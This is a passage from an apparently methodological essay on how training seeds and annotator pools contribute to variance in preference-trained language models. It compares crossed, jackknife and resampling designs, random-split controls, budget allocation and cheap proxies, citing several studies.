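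Ensemble members may share parameters, so readers should check what they have in common. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports results for ten "independently trained" reward models that were separate output layers on one base model, which the researchers had partly trained and then frozen. Only 20,480 parameters differed between them. The ten models gave the same response very different scores, with variances from 3 to 14. The gap between the preferred and the rejected response also varied, so the models differed by more than a constant.

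This design omits most of what a full retraining would change, and it may exaggerate the part it does measure. With the base frozen, fitting a linear output layer to the comparisons is a convex problem, so different starting points should lead to nearly the same solution if training runs long enough. Much of the reported disagreement may therefore come from stopping training early. The variances are not a good guide to the spread between ten complete retrainings.

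### When the seed matters more than the method

Two papers from 2026 show seed variation large enough to overturn conclusions. Neither involved training on human preferences, so their figures do not carry over directly.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in adapter weights and data order scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The usual error bar for a test of that size, which reflects the choice of questions, was ±3.4 points. If that is a 95 per cent margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, less than half the standard deviation across seeds.

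The 7.7-point range was larger than any difference the project had measured between datasets or between recipes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. These seed counts are rough, because the standard deviation was estimated from three runs and could be anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points.

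Most of the range came from one run, which failed to give its answer in the requested form 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the other two. Other outcomes varied little. All three models reasoned in Greek when asked in Greek, and their reasoning typically ran to between 132 and 152 words. A laboratory therefore needs a separate estimate of seed variation for each outcome it reports.

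Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a model to decide when an assistant should join a group conversation. One reward counted only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They measured this dependence by counting the decisions that changed when they replaced the reasoning with filler text, then subtracting the number that changed when the first half of the reasoning stayed in place. The table gives the result as a share of all decisions.

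| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Accuracy and dependence | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

A paper with only seed 2 would have reported a large benefit from the bonus, and one with only seed 3 would have reported harm. Each run's result was statistically significant because the significance test treats the conversations as the sample and ignores the variation between runs. With the three runs as the sample, the difference between the means is 0.056 with a standard error of 0.054, so the data do not show that the bonus helped. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the test item, is the right unit for comparing rewards.

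### Can seeds stand in for annotators?

Retraining a model with ten seeds is often easier than hiring ten groups of annotators, and many datasets keep only one combined label per item. If models trained with different seeds disagreed on the same items that annotators do, a laboratory could estimate annotator disagreement without collecting more labels.

In *SeedBERT*, Sampath, Lin and Morency (2023) trained copies of the language model BERT on the combined emotion labels for 500 video clips, each rated by five annotators. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. Each copy was meant to represent one arbitrary annotator, on the theory that people disagree partly because they attend to different parts of a sentence. A majority vote of the copies was right 30.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20.4 per cent for a single BERT. It also outperformed two models trained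 on the individual ratings.

These results are weak evidence for the idea. A majority vote can improve accuracy by cancelling its members' errors, even if the annotators agreed about every clip. Sampath and colleagues acknowledge that all the models scored poorly on a small dataset. Their evidence that the copies reproduce the spread of human ratings comes from inspecting examples, including one close match. They also noticed that some copies favoured particular emotions, as a person might, but real annotators may not share a copy's random bias towards anger.

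A better test is whether models are uncertain about the same items that people disagree about. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) tested this on images with labels from many annotators. A single model's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at only 0.24 to 0.55, and using the disagreement among several almost equally good models improved the match only modestly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and published the individual HelpSteer2 judgments that the original release had combined. Annotators diverged on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these pairs, the most common cause was response length, which contributed to about four in ten disagreements. Outright errors contributed to 14 per cent in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

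Standard reward models still gave clearly different scores to the two responses in pairs that divided annotators. One trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores separated the responses by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged, and 0.86 when most called a tie. Zhang and colleagues then tried to use a small reward gap to detect disagreement. They measured how often this method ranked a divisive pair as more divisive than an agreed one, which guessing would do half the time (a score of 0.5). The reward models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even those trained on every annotator's label.

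This test used single reward models, so it does not rule out that models trained with different seeds would disagree where annotators do. But we should not generally expect this, because seed variation reflects what the labels and the training procedure leave undetermined, and differences between annotators can persist even when the labels determine the model completely.

| Kind of request | Two annotators | Two seeds |
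|---|---|---|
| Common in the training data; 60 per cent of people prefer response A | Disagree 48 per cent of the time | Learn nearly the same reward gap, about 0.41 |
| Unlike the training data; the better response is obvious to people | Almost always agree | May give very different scores |

Collecting more labels from the same pool would make the models trained with the two seeds in the first row agree even more closely, but it would not resolve the disagreement among annotators.

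A seed ensemble is still useful for finding prompts on which a reward model is uncertain, but predicting where people will disagree requires training on their individual labels. Zhang and colleagues used all the annotators' labels to train reward models that predict a distribution of scores instead of a single score. These models reached 0.58 to 0.65 on the same test, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Anyone who wants to use seeds to predict disagreement between people can first test the method by collecting several people's labels on a few hundred held-out items and checking whether scores vary most across seeds on the items that divide people.

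## Retraining on different annotators

To find out how much a trained model depends on its annotators, a laboratory has to change the annotators, retrain and compare the results. It can do this in four ways, which differ in how many new labels they need and which kinds of annotator variance they detect.

### Four designs

In the most direct design, the laboratory hires several separate pools of annotators, has each pool label the same items under the same instructions, and trains models on each pool's labels. The models can differ because of the individuals in each pool or because of how the laboratory recruited them. To separate these two causes, the laboratory needs at least two pools from each vendor, since two pools from the same vendor differ only in their individuals.

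A laboratory with an existing dataset can instead split its annotators into disjoint groups and train a model on each group's labels. This requires no new labels, but each model gets only a fraction of the data. All the groups were also recruited the same way and given the same instructions, so the comparison can't show the effect of either.

Leaving out one group of annotators at a time lets each model train on most of the data. The laboratory might divide the annotators into five groups and train five models, each leaving out a different group. Testing each model on the labels from its omitted group shows how well it predicts the labels of new people from the same pool. Giving all five models the same safety test shows how much the result depends on any one group.

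The last option is to resample whole annotators with replacement. The laboratory draws 40 names at random from a list of 40 annotators, putting each name back before the next draw. It trains on those people's labels, counting someone's labels twice if their name came up twice, and then repeats this with new sets of 40 names. Each set contains about 25 different people on average. The laboratory must draw people rather than individual labels, because drawing labels would put nearly every annotator in nearly every training set, and the results would hardly reflect the differences between people.

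### Keeping the items, labels and seeds equal

Whichever design the laboratory uses, the sets of labels should cover the same items. This is easy with separate pools of annotators but often impossible with an existing dataset, because many projects collect only one label per item. Splitting the annotators into groups then splits the items too, and one model might refuse more often than another only because its annotators saw more dangerous prompts. If several people labelled each item, the laboratory can choose one label per item from each group.

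Each training set should also contain the same number of labels. If women supplied 60 per cent of a dataset and men 40 per cent, a model trained on the women's labels may do better just because it had more data. Resampling annotators causes a similar problem when workloads are uneven, since drawing a prolific annotator twice makes the training set larger. The laboratory can fix both problems by cutting every training set to the same size.

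Finally, the laboratory should train on every set of labels with the same seeds, as in the crossed design described earlier.

### How clearly each design shows personal differences

Suppose a dataset has 40 annotators with equal workloads. If each had labeled the whole dataset alone, and a model had been trained on each set of labels, the models' harmful-response rates would have had a variance of 80, or a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If each annotator's influence is proportional to their number of labels, the random selection of these 40 annotators contributes a variance of 80/40 = 2. If the residual variance is 1 per run and the laboratory averages over three shared seeds, the residual adds 1/3 to the variance of each average.

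All four designs can estimate the 2, but the variance they actually produce between models is different and needs rescaling.

| Design | Variance between models from personal differences | Multiply by | Residual variance after multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pools of 40 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Five disjoint groups of 8 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Leaving out one of five groups | 0.625 | 3.2 | 1.07 |
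| Resampling 40 annotators | 1.95 | 1.03 | 0.34 |

The figure for leaving one group out is small because any two training sets share three of their four groups. Let *g_i* be the outcome if group *i* supplied all the labels, and let *v* be the variance of the *g_i*, here 10. A model trained without group *i* has the outcome

$$T_i = \frac{(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 + g_5) - g_i}{4}$$

The sum is the same for all five models, so only *g_i*/4 varies, and its variance is *v*/16 = 0.625. The variance for a full pool of five groups is *v*/5 = 2, which is 3.2 times as large. The correction, which statisticians call the jackknife, is to multiply the variance across the five models by 3.2. A laboratory that reports the uncorrected spread will understate the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.8. Multiplying also magnifies the residual, so the laboratory should subtract the residual first and will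 need more seeds than in the other designs.

Disjoint groups seem to give the clearest result, but each model is trained on only a fifth of the data. Training on so few labels may increase the variance between seeds, and when a model is trained on eight people, each person's influence may not follow the simple proportion that the calculation assumes. I would be cautious about extrapolating the result to a full pool without also training a few models on larger groups.

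Only separate annotator pools can show the effect of recruitment, which adds to the 2. The other designs leave it out, however many models the laboratory trains.

### The random-split control

Suppose the 40 annotators are 20 women and 20 men, and the models trained on the women's labels have a harmful-response rate 5 points lower than those trained on the men's. With three shared seeds, the residual alone gives this difference a standard error of √(2 × 1/3), or 0.82 points. The difference is about six times its standard error, so it looks like strong evidence that models learn different behavior from women's and men's labels.

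However, any two sets of 20 people would produce different models. With the personal differences assumed above, the variance of the difference between two random sets is 2 × 80/20 = 8. Adding the residual gives 8.67, a standard deviation of 2.9 points. About one random split in eleven would give a difference of 5 points or more in either direction. The laboratory has good evidence that the labels from these 20 women and these 20 men had different effects, but only weak evidence that gender is the reason.

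To check, the laboratory can ignore gender, divide the same 40 people into two random sets of 20, and repeat the whole comparison with the same number of labels and the same seeds. It then does this again with new random splits. If *b* of *B* random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

With 19 random splits, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.05. A laboratory that can train on only three or four splits cannot run this test, but it can still see whether random sets of people typically differ by half a point or by several points.

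The random sets have to resemble the real groups in everything except the trait under study. All of an annotator's labels should go into the same set, because labels split across both sets would pull both models the same way, and the annotator's effect would cancel out when the models are compared. If the women and men labelled partly different items, the random sets should differ in their items to the same extent, so that the control accounts for differences in items as well as annotators.

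The same idea works with the other designs. The laboratory can test whether two vendors differ by mixing their annotators and dividing them at random. It can test whether leaving out one demographic group matters by also leaving out random groups of the same size. Resampling needs no separate control when the aim is only to measure differences between individual annotators, because its draws are already random.

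Orlikowski and colleagues used random groups as a control of this kind in their work on toxic comments. Without them, any benefit from adding group layers to the model could have looked like an effect of demographics.

### Five groups of InstructGPT annotators

In the InstructGPT experiment, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models with three seeds, leaving out one of five groups of annotators at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6 ± 0.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4 per cent for annotators whose labels were in the training data.

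The 2.8-point gap is reassuring about new annotators from the same pool, and it may even overstate their effect. Roughly 40 contractors labeled the data, and most comparisons had a label from only one of them, so holding out a group usually meant new items as well as new people. The new items may account for some of the gap.

The published intervals do not show how much of the variation came from the groups and how much from the seeds. If the ± 0.9 is a 95 per cent confidence interval that treats all fifteen combinations of group and seed as independent, the accuracies had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If it was calculated from five group averages, those averages had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Either way, many mixtures of group and seed variation would give the same interval.

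The interval is wider for held-out annotators at least partly because each held-out score comes from one group and each training score from four. Held-out scores are therefore based on fewer people and comparisons, and would vary more even if the groups had identical preferences. Different preferences could also widen the interval, but the extra width alone doesn't show that the groups differ.

These accuracies describe only the reward models. To find out whether the policy depends on the annotator group, Ouyang and colleagues would have had to train a policy with each reward model and compare the policies' responses.

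People who had produced no training data also judged the finished models, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators did. This is evidence that the improvement was not specific to the training annotators' taste. But the new people were judging the same models, and a model trained on their labels might have behaved differently.

### Demographic groups on seven base models

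Ali, Zhao and colleagues went further and trained policies on the labels of different groups (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, 2025). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses, mostly to provocative questions about gender, on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then used DPO to train one model on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings for each group in a comparison. They repeated this for seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses.

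| Groups compared | Outcome | Average difference over seven base models | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

Both outcomes are scored from 0 to 1. The differences are modest compared with the effects of other choices in the same project. Training on every toxicity rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untrained model, while training on the majority rating for each response lowered it by 0.158. This gap of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

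The results also show that a laboratory cannot predict the effect of retraining from a group's average rating. Conservatives rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet the models trained on conservatives' ratings were less emotionally aware. This can happen because DPO trains a model on which of two responses is better, so giving every response a higher score does not make the model more emotionally aware.

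#### What the intervals cover

Ali and colleagues combined the seven results with a random-effects meta-analysis, a method that medical researchers use to pool clinical trials. Each base model's result gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

where σ²_i is the uncertainty of the result for base model *i* and τ² is the estimated variance between base models. The interval therefore supports a claim about other base models trained on the same people's ratings. It does not support a claim about other liberals and conservatives, because all seven models in each comparison learned from the same two groups. If the liberals in the sample happened to include several people with unusual taste, all seven models would reflect it. Adding a hundred base models would narrow the interval without making the sample of people any more representative.

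Neither the paper nor its supplement mentions repeating the training with different seeds. If the researchers trained each base model once per group, the estimated variance between base models includes chance differences between those runs. The interval then allows for some seed variation, but nobody can separate it from the differences between architectures.

There is no mention of a random-split control either, though one would matter a great deal here. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity ratings within the groups. Two random samples of conservatives might therefore also have produced noticeably different models.

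The groups also rated different sets of responses, because each participant's responses were drawn at random from a set of about 1,760. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings for each quality. If those ratings and an equal number from White participants were spread at random over the set, each group would have rated about a third of the responses, and only about a third of those would also have been rated by the other group. Random assignment prevents a systematic bias towards one kind of item, but chance differences remain, and all seven base models share them.

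The small number of ratings per person adds another source of random variation. A participant who rates five responses from such a large set will seldom rate two responses to the same prompt, so many of the training pairs probably combine ratings from two people, and a response can win because its rater was more generous. Ali and colleagues' result is good evidence that different sets of annotators can shift a policy's behaviour in similar ways across many base models. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with random groups to establish whether politics, ethnicity or gender caused the shifts.

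### Changing the political mixture

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* provides a cleaner comparison with seeds, but it does not use individual annotators. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For each question, they found the most common answer among Democrats and among Republicans, and they kept the 200 questions on which the two differed. They then built eleven training sets, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

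They trained three base models on each mixture with five recipes and, for the political questions, three seeds. The training examples stayed the same across seeds. The outcome was an agreement score, calculated as

$$\frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}$$

where *n_D* is the number of questions on which the model gave the Democratic majority's answer and *n_R* is the number on which it gave the Republican majority's.

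The mixture had a very large effect on the score. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, the scores of one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the eleven mixtures. A training set with 40 per cent Democratic answers gave a score of 0.26, and one with 60 per cent gave 0.72. The typical standard deviation across seeds was 0.042 for this model and recipe. Across all fifteen combinations of model and recipe, the typical standard deviation was between 0.012 and 0.076.

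#### From a mixture to a pool of annotators

These figures give a rough estimate of how much random hiring might change the score. Suppose a laboratory hires 40 annotators at random from a population divided equally between the two parties. The share of Democrats in its pool has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 0.079. Near an even mixture, the score rose by 0.46 when the share of Democratic answers rose by 0.20, a ratio of 2.3. If every annotator gave their party's majority answer, random hiring would therefore give the score a standard deviation of 2.3 × 0.079 = 0.18, more than four times the standard deviation across seeds.

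But real annotators do not all choose their party's majority answer. Suppose that on a typical question, 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans choose the Democratic majority's answer. A change in the share of Democrats then changes the mixture of answers only a fifth as much, and the standard deviation of the score falls to about 0.036, slightly below the standard deviation across seeds. Differences between people of the same party would add to this, but the experiment did not measure them because it used a single majority answer for each party.

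The choice of questions also makes the effect look larger than it would be in an ordinary preference dataset, where most annotators agree about most items. Part of the effect may also have little to do with politics, because the models had evidently learned to prefer certain option numbers as well as certain opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options in the test, changing the mixture usually moved the score in the opposite direction.

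The training recipe also affected the size of the result. On questions whose content appeared in the training data, most recipes exaggerated the mixture, so that a modest majority of Democratic answers in the data produced a much larger majority in the model's answers. The exaggeration was weakest when the last training stage was GRPO. On questions with new content, the mixture had a smaller effect, which levelled off when either party supplied more than about 70 per cent of the answers. Annotator variance measured with one recipe may therefore differ from that measured with another.

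### Crossed studies of other choices

None of these experiments shows how much of a policy's variance comes from the human annotators and how much comes from the seed. Ouyang and colleagues varied both, but report averages over the groups and seeds. Ali and colleagues report no seeds, and the political-mixture experiment has no individual annotators. To separate the two sources, a laboratory would have to publish the result for every combination of annotator pool and seed, as in the earlier table of four pools and three seeds.

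Two analogous studies have done a full crossed analysis of other choices that shape what a model learns, but their percentages do not carry over to annotators. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, described earlier, crossed model-written reward functions with training seeds. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, studied a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click or type. They trained it to correct three specific mistakes, and for each mistake they crossed three fresh batches of training data with eight seeds.

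The table gives shares of variance in per cent. Those for the website tasks follow from Sahu and Pandey's published standard deviations.

| Task | Choice crossed with the seed | That choice | Seed | Residual | Test screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a key and opening a door | Reward function | 96 | 0 | 4 | – |
| Finding a key in a set of corridors | Reward function | 50 | 0 | 50 | – |
| Reaching a target with a simulated arm | Reward function | 19 | 23 | 57 | – |
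| Hopping forward on one leg | Reward function | 7 | 30 | 63 | – |
| Stopping once an order is complete | Batch of data | 16 | 8 | 53 | 23 |
| Clicking the right form field | Batch of data | 21 | 9 | 35 | 35 |
| Clicking a search filter | Batch of data | 48 | 10 | 34 | 7 |

Reward functions account for nearly all the variance in the door task and very little in the hopping task, even though the researchers used the same kind of experiment for both. The estimates are imprecise, but their 95 per cent intervals do not overlap (66 to 100 per cent for the door task and 0 to 63 per cent for hopping). Annotators may similarly matter a great deal for one safety outcome and hardly at all for another, so a laboratory should estimate the variance components separately for each outcome.

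There is reason to expect annotator pools to matter less than reward functions did in the door task. A language model can write a function that rewards the wrong behaviour, so that the agent never learns to open the door. Screened annotators are unlikely to produce labels that useless. The paper also says that its results are not a claim about training on human feedback.

The batches in Sahu and Pandey's study are also an imperfect stand-in for annotators, because each new batch contained new situations but the same model supplied all the corrections. This is like changing the items in a preference dataset while keeping the same annotator.

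#### Retraining variation hidden in the residual

Sahu and Pandey conclude that the seed is never the main source of variation, since its share is at most about 10 per cent. This is true of the seed's average effect, but retraining on the same batch also changes the residual, as in the four-pool example. In the search-filter task, where the outcome runs from 0 to 1, the seed effect and the residual together have a standard deviation of √(0.12² + 0.22²), or 0.25. The standard deviation between batches is 0.26.

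In the other two tasks, the combined figures are 0.19 and 0.15, while the batches contribute 0.10 in each. Repeating the training on fixed data therefore changed the result more than a new batch did. Some of the residual may be an interaction between particular batches and seeds. Some comes from uncontrolled differences between runs. For example, the same configuration for the search-filter task succeeded on 5 per cent of test screens in one run and 86 per cent in another.

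#### Why resampling one dataset can understate the variance

Sahu and Pandey also tested a shortcut for the search-filter task, taking different subsamples of one batch instead of collecting fresh batches. The standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18. With independent batches, three of ten runs had a success rate below 10 per cent, but none of the 24 runs on subsamples did. Someone who had used only the subsamples would have concluded that the method was fairly dependable.

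Splitting annotators into disjoint groups, leaving one group out and resampling annotators all reuse a single round of annotation. They therefore cannot show how the results would change if annotators were recruited differently, or if the dataset included a kind of annotator it now lacks. A laboratory that uses one of these cheaper designs can check it by hiring one new pool of annotators, having them label the same items and retraining with the same seeds. One new pool is too few to estimate a variance, but if the result falls far outside the range suggested by the existing annotators, the laboratory's variance estimate is too small to support a claim about new pools.

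## Dividing a limited budget between annotators and seeds

A laboratory that knows its variance components, even roughly, can predict how precise a study will be before paying for it. In a crossed design with *P* annotator pools and *S* seeds, the variance of the mean over all runs is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{PS}$$

Only more pools reduce the first term.

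### Twelve runs, four designs

Suppose a laboratory can afford twelve training runs and expects the same variance components as in the four-pool table: 5.67 for pools, 0.5 for seeds and 1 for the residual.

| Design | Pool term | Seed term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool, twelve seeds | 5.67 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2.41 |
| Four pools, the same three seeds | 1.42 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.29 |
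| Twelve pools, one shared seed | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.03 |
| Twelve pools, a different seed for each | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Giving each of the twelve pools its own seed is the most precise design because every run draws a new pool and a new seed, so both sources of variation average out over twelve draws. The laboratory can calculate the standard error without knowing the variance components, by dividing the standard deviation of the twelve results by √12. The 95 per cent interval is about ±1.7 points, compared with roughly ±4 for four pools and three seeds, where the estimate of the error comes mainly from four pool means.

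However, the laboratory can't explain the spread. If one model has an unusually high harmful-response rate, its labels or its seed could be the cause, and no other run shares either of them. The laboratory can use the twelve results to estimate only the total variance of 7.17.

If all twelve pools share one seed, the seed shifts every result by the same amount, so its effect doesn't appear in their spread. The laboratory would typically calculate a standard error of √(6.67/12), or 0.75, when the correct figure for a claim about new seeds is 1.03.

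Six pools, each with its own two seeds, are a good compromise. The standard error is also 1.03, but the laboratory hires half as many pools, and the difference between the two models in each pool shows how much retraining alone changes the result.

### What the labels cost

The comparison above counts only training runs. If each pool's labels cost *c_a*, each run costs *c_r*, and each pool has its own seeds, a standard result from cluster sampling gives the best number of seeds per pool:

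$$S = \sqrt{\frac{c_a}{c_r} \times \frac{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}{\sigma_a^2}}$$

With the components above, the second fraction is 0.26. If a pool's labels cost ten times as much as a run, the best number of seeds per pool is 1.6, so the laboratory should train one or two models per pool. If they cost a hundred times as much, it should train about five. Suppose each pool's labels cost as much as ten runs and the total budget would cover 120 runs. Ten pools with two seeds each give a standard error of 0.80, while five pools with fourteen seeds each cost the same and give 1.07.

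These figures assume that every new pool supplies a full set of labels. A laboratory with a fixed budget of 12,000 labels could instead collect all 12,000 from one pool, 3,000 from each of four pools, or 1,000 from each of twelve. But a model trained on 1,000 labels may refuse more or less often than one trained on 12,000, regardless of who supplied them. The twelve-pool design could therefore give a precise estimate of the harmful-response rate for models trained on 1,000 labels, even though the laboratory has no plans to release such a model.

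Dividing the same people into more pools doesn't make the mean more precise either, because smaller pools vary more. As with the disjoint groups described earlier, this helps the laboratory estimate the variance from personal differences, but only adding new people can reduce it.

Before dividing a budget of 12,000 labels among several annotator pools, a laboratory can train a few models on 1,000, 3,000 and 12,000 labels from one existing pool. If the outcome changes between 1,000 and 3,000 labels but hardly changes above 3,000, the laboratory can probably split the budget into four pools of 3,000 labels, but not into twelve pools of 1,000.

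### More annotators, more labels per item or more runs

Whether to spend the budget on annotators or seeds depends on the claim. For a claim about a harmful-response rate, the laboratory needs more annotators, because going from three to twelve seeds on each of four pools takes 36 more runs and lowers the standard error only from 1.29 to 1.22.

When comparing two methods on shared labels, adding more runs can be enough. In the earlier table of differences, where the pool component was only 0.33, going from three to twelve seeds lowers the standard error from 0.41 to 0.32. Hiring eight more pools and using one seed for each of the twelve would give about the same standard error, 0.33, but require far more labelling.

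Research on how many labels to collect per item is conflicting, and nearly all of it concerns test sets. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, when the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could make a comparison more reproducible.

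The outcome being measured explains at least some of the conflict. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues with a dataset of toxic comments, one rating per comment worked best for scoring models against the majority label, while 20 worked best for scoring how closely their predictions matched the whole distribution of ratings. On the DICES safety conversations, 100 ratings per conversation worked best for matching the distribution, so 1,000 ratings covered only ten conversations. I would not limit a safety test to ten conversations on this evidence, since they can't cover many kinds of harm. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that the best allocation depends on the objective.

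A reward model learns from many similar items at once, so a laboratory collecting training labels will usually gain more by spreading them over new items and new annotators than by collecting several labels per item. Several labels per item are worth paying for if the laboratory plans to compare groups of annotators later, because each group's model can then train on the same items.

Planners will also set the budget too low if they ignore who supplied each label. In the toxic-comments data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. After accounting for this, detecting a difference in accuracy required 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

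### What a pilot can settle

A small pilot can estimate the variance components but gives a poor estimate of how many pools to hire. Suppose a laboratory wants a standard error of 1 point and will give each pool its own seed. The estimated variance between pools, 5.67, implies eight pools. But the 95 per cent interval for that variance ran from about 1.6 to 83, which implies anything from 4 to 85 pools. A pilot with two pools is almost useless, since the interval for the standard deviation between pools would run from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

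Pilots are better for deciding what to buy next. Messing simulated pilots for evaluations that use model judges. Under the study's default assumptions, the planning formula identified the most useful purchase in all 1,000 simulations. Those pilots contained many more observations than a retraining study could afford, so a laboratory retraining models should expect less certainty. If the items, instructions and recipe stay the same, it can count the pilot pools towards the full study and add more in stages. It should choose the stopping rule in advance, because stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow tends to produce intervals that are too narrow.

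### Cheaper substitutes and how they fail

#### Training only the reward models

A laboratory can save most of the compute by training a reward model on each annotator pool's labels without training a policy. However, the usual measure, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, may not predict the policy's performance well. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies with a handful of reward models and found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between the reward models' accuracy and the policies' average performance. The correlations were above 0.9 for a stricter score that also required the reward model to give a sound reason for its choice.

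*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on another explained more than 60 per cent. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a reward model could score well and still produce a much worse policy if the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

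A laboratory can measure something closer to the outcome it cares about by sampling 16 responses to each safety prompt, using each pool's reward model to pick the best one, and recording how often the chosen response is harmful. This still doesn't measure what happens when reinforcement learning moves the policy towards unfamiliar responses.

#### Training smaller or shorter

Experiments on small models can give the wrong variance for larger ones, as well as the wrong average. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, found a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points with 7 billion parameters and less than 0.5 with 32 billion, so the variance was at least two to four times as large at the smaller size. The three training conditions ranked the same at both sizes.

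Hyperparameter rankings do not always hold across model sizes. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five sizes of the Qwen3 model with the same nine combinations of learning rate and β. On chat benchmarks, the rankings for the two smallest models were negatively correlated with those for the three largest. Over all benchmarks, the best combination for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model. Evaluating the larger model itself after 30 per cent of its training identified its best combination. Each combination had only one seed, so chance may account for some of the reversals.

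Evidence from pretraining is more encouraging. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 text collections and found that, in about 80 per cent of pairs, the collection that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also found that changes in training data generally had similar effects on small and large models. The agreement still depends on training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at much lower ones. But whole text collections differ far more than the labels of two annotator groups hired through one vendor, and noise can more easily change a ranking when the real differences are small.

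#### Resampling what already exists

Resampling the annotators in an existing dataset requires no new labelling, but a model must still be trained on each resample, and the resampling must account for the structure of the data. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) studied data such as film ratings, where every rating belongs to both a person and a film. Owen's method draws people and films separately, with replacement, and keeps the ratings that the drawn people gave to the drawn films. No bootstrap can estimate the variance of such data exactly, and this one overstates it slightly.

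In the earlier example of 40 annotators with 100 labels each, a correlation of 0.1 within each person's labels, and one label per item, the variance of the average label is 10.9σ²/4,000. Resampling individual labels would estimate this variance as about σ²/4,000. Owen's method would estimate it as about 12.9σ²/4,000, which makes the standard error only 9 per cent too large. These formulas apply to averages, and a trained model may respond differently, particularly because resampling repeats some items and removes others.

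Testing one model repeatedly is cheaper still. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models safer without making them less helpful, sampled five responses to each of 50 prompts from fixed models because retraining every model with several seeds cost too much. Win rates varied by a few points. The paper correctly treats this variation as sampling noise and says that repeated sampling does not replace retraining with several seeds.

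#### Before carrying a cheap result over

A laboratory should run the full pipeline on at least a few of the same pools before it relies on a cheap estimate:

1. Choose the pools before looking at the cheap results. The two pools that differ most in a cheap experiment probably do so partly by chance, and their gap will tend to shrink in any second experiment.
2. Use the safety outcome that the paper will report, with training settings suited to the full model.
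3. Train at least two or three seeds per pool, because the seed component has to come from the full pipeline.
4. Compare the size of the differences between pools as well as their order.

Suppose pools 1 and 4 differ by 3 points in the small model and 1.5 points in the full one. If all differences shrink by half, the pool component shrinks to a quarter, from 5.67 to about 1.4. One pair gives only a rough conversion, but using 5.67 unchanged would be worse. If the order of several pools changes between the two models by more than the seeds can explain, the laboratory should discard the small-model estimate.

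### The same planning for model judges

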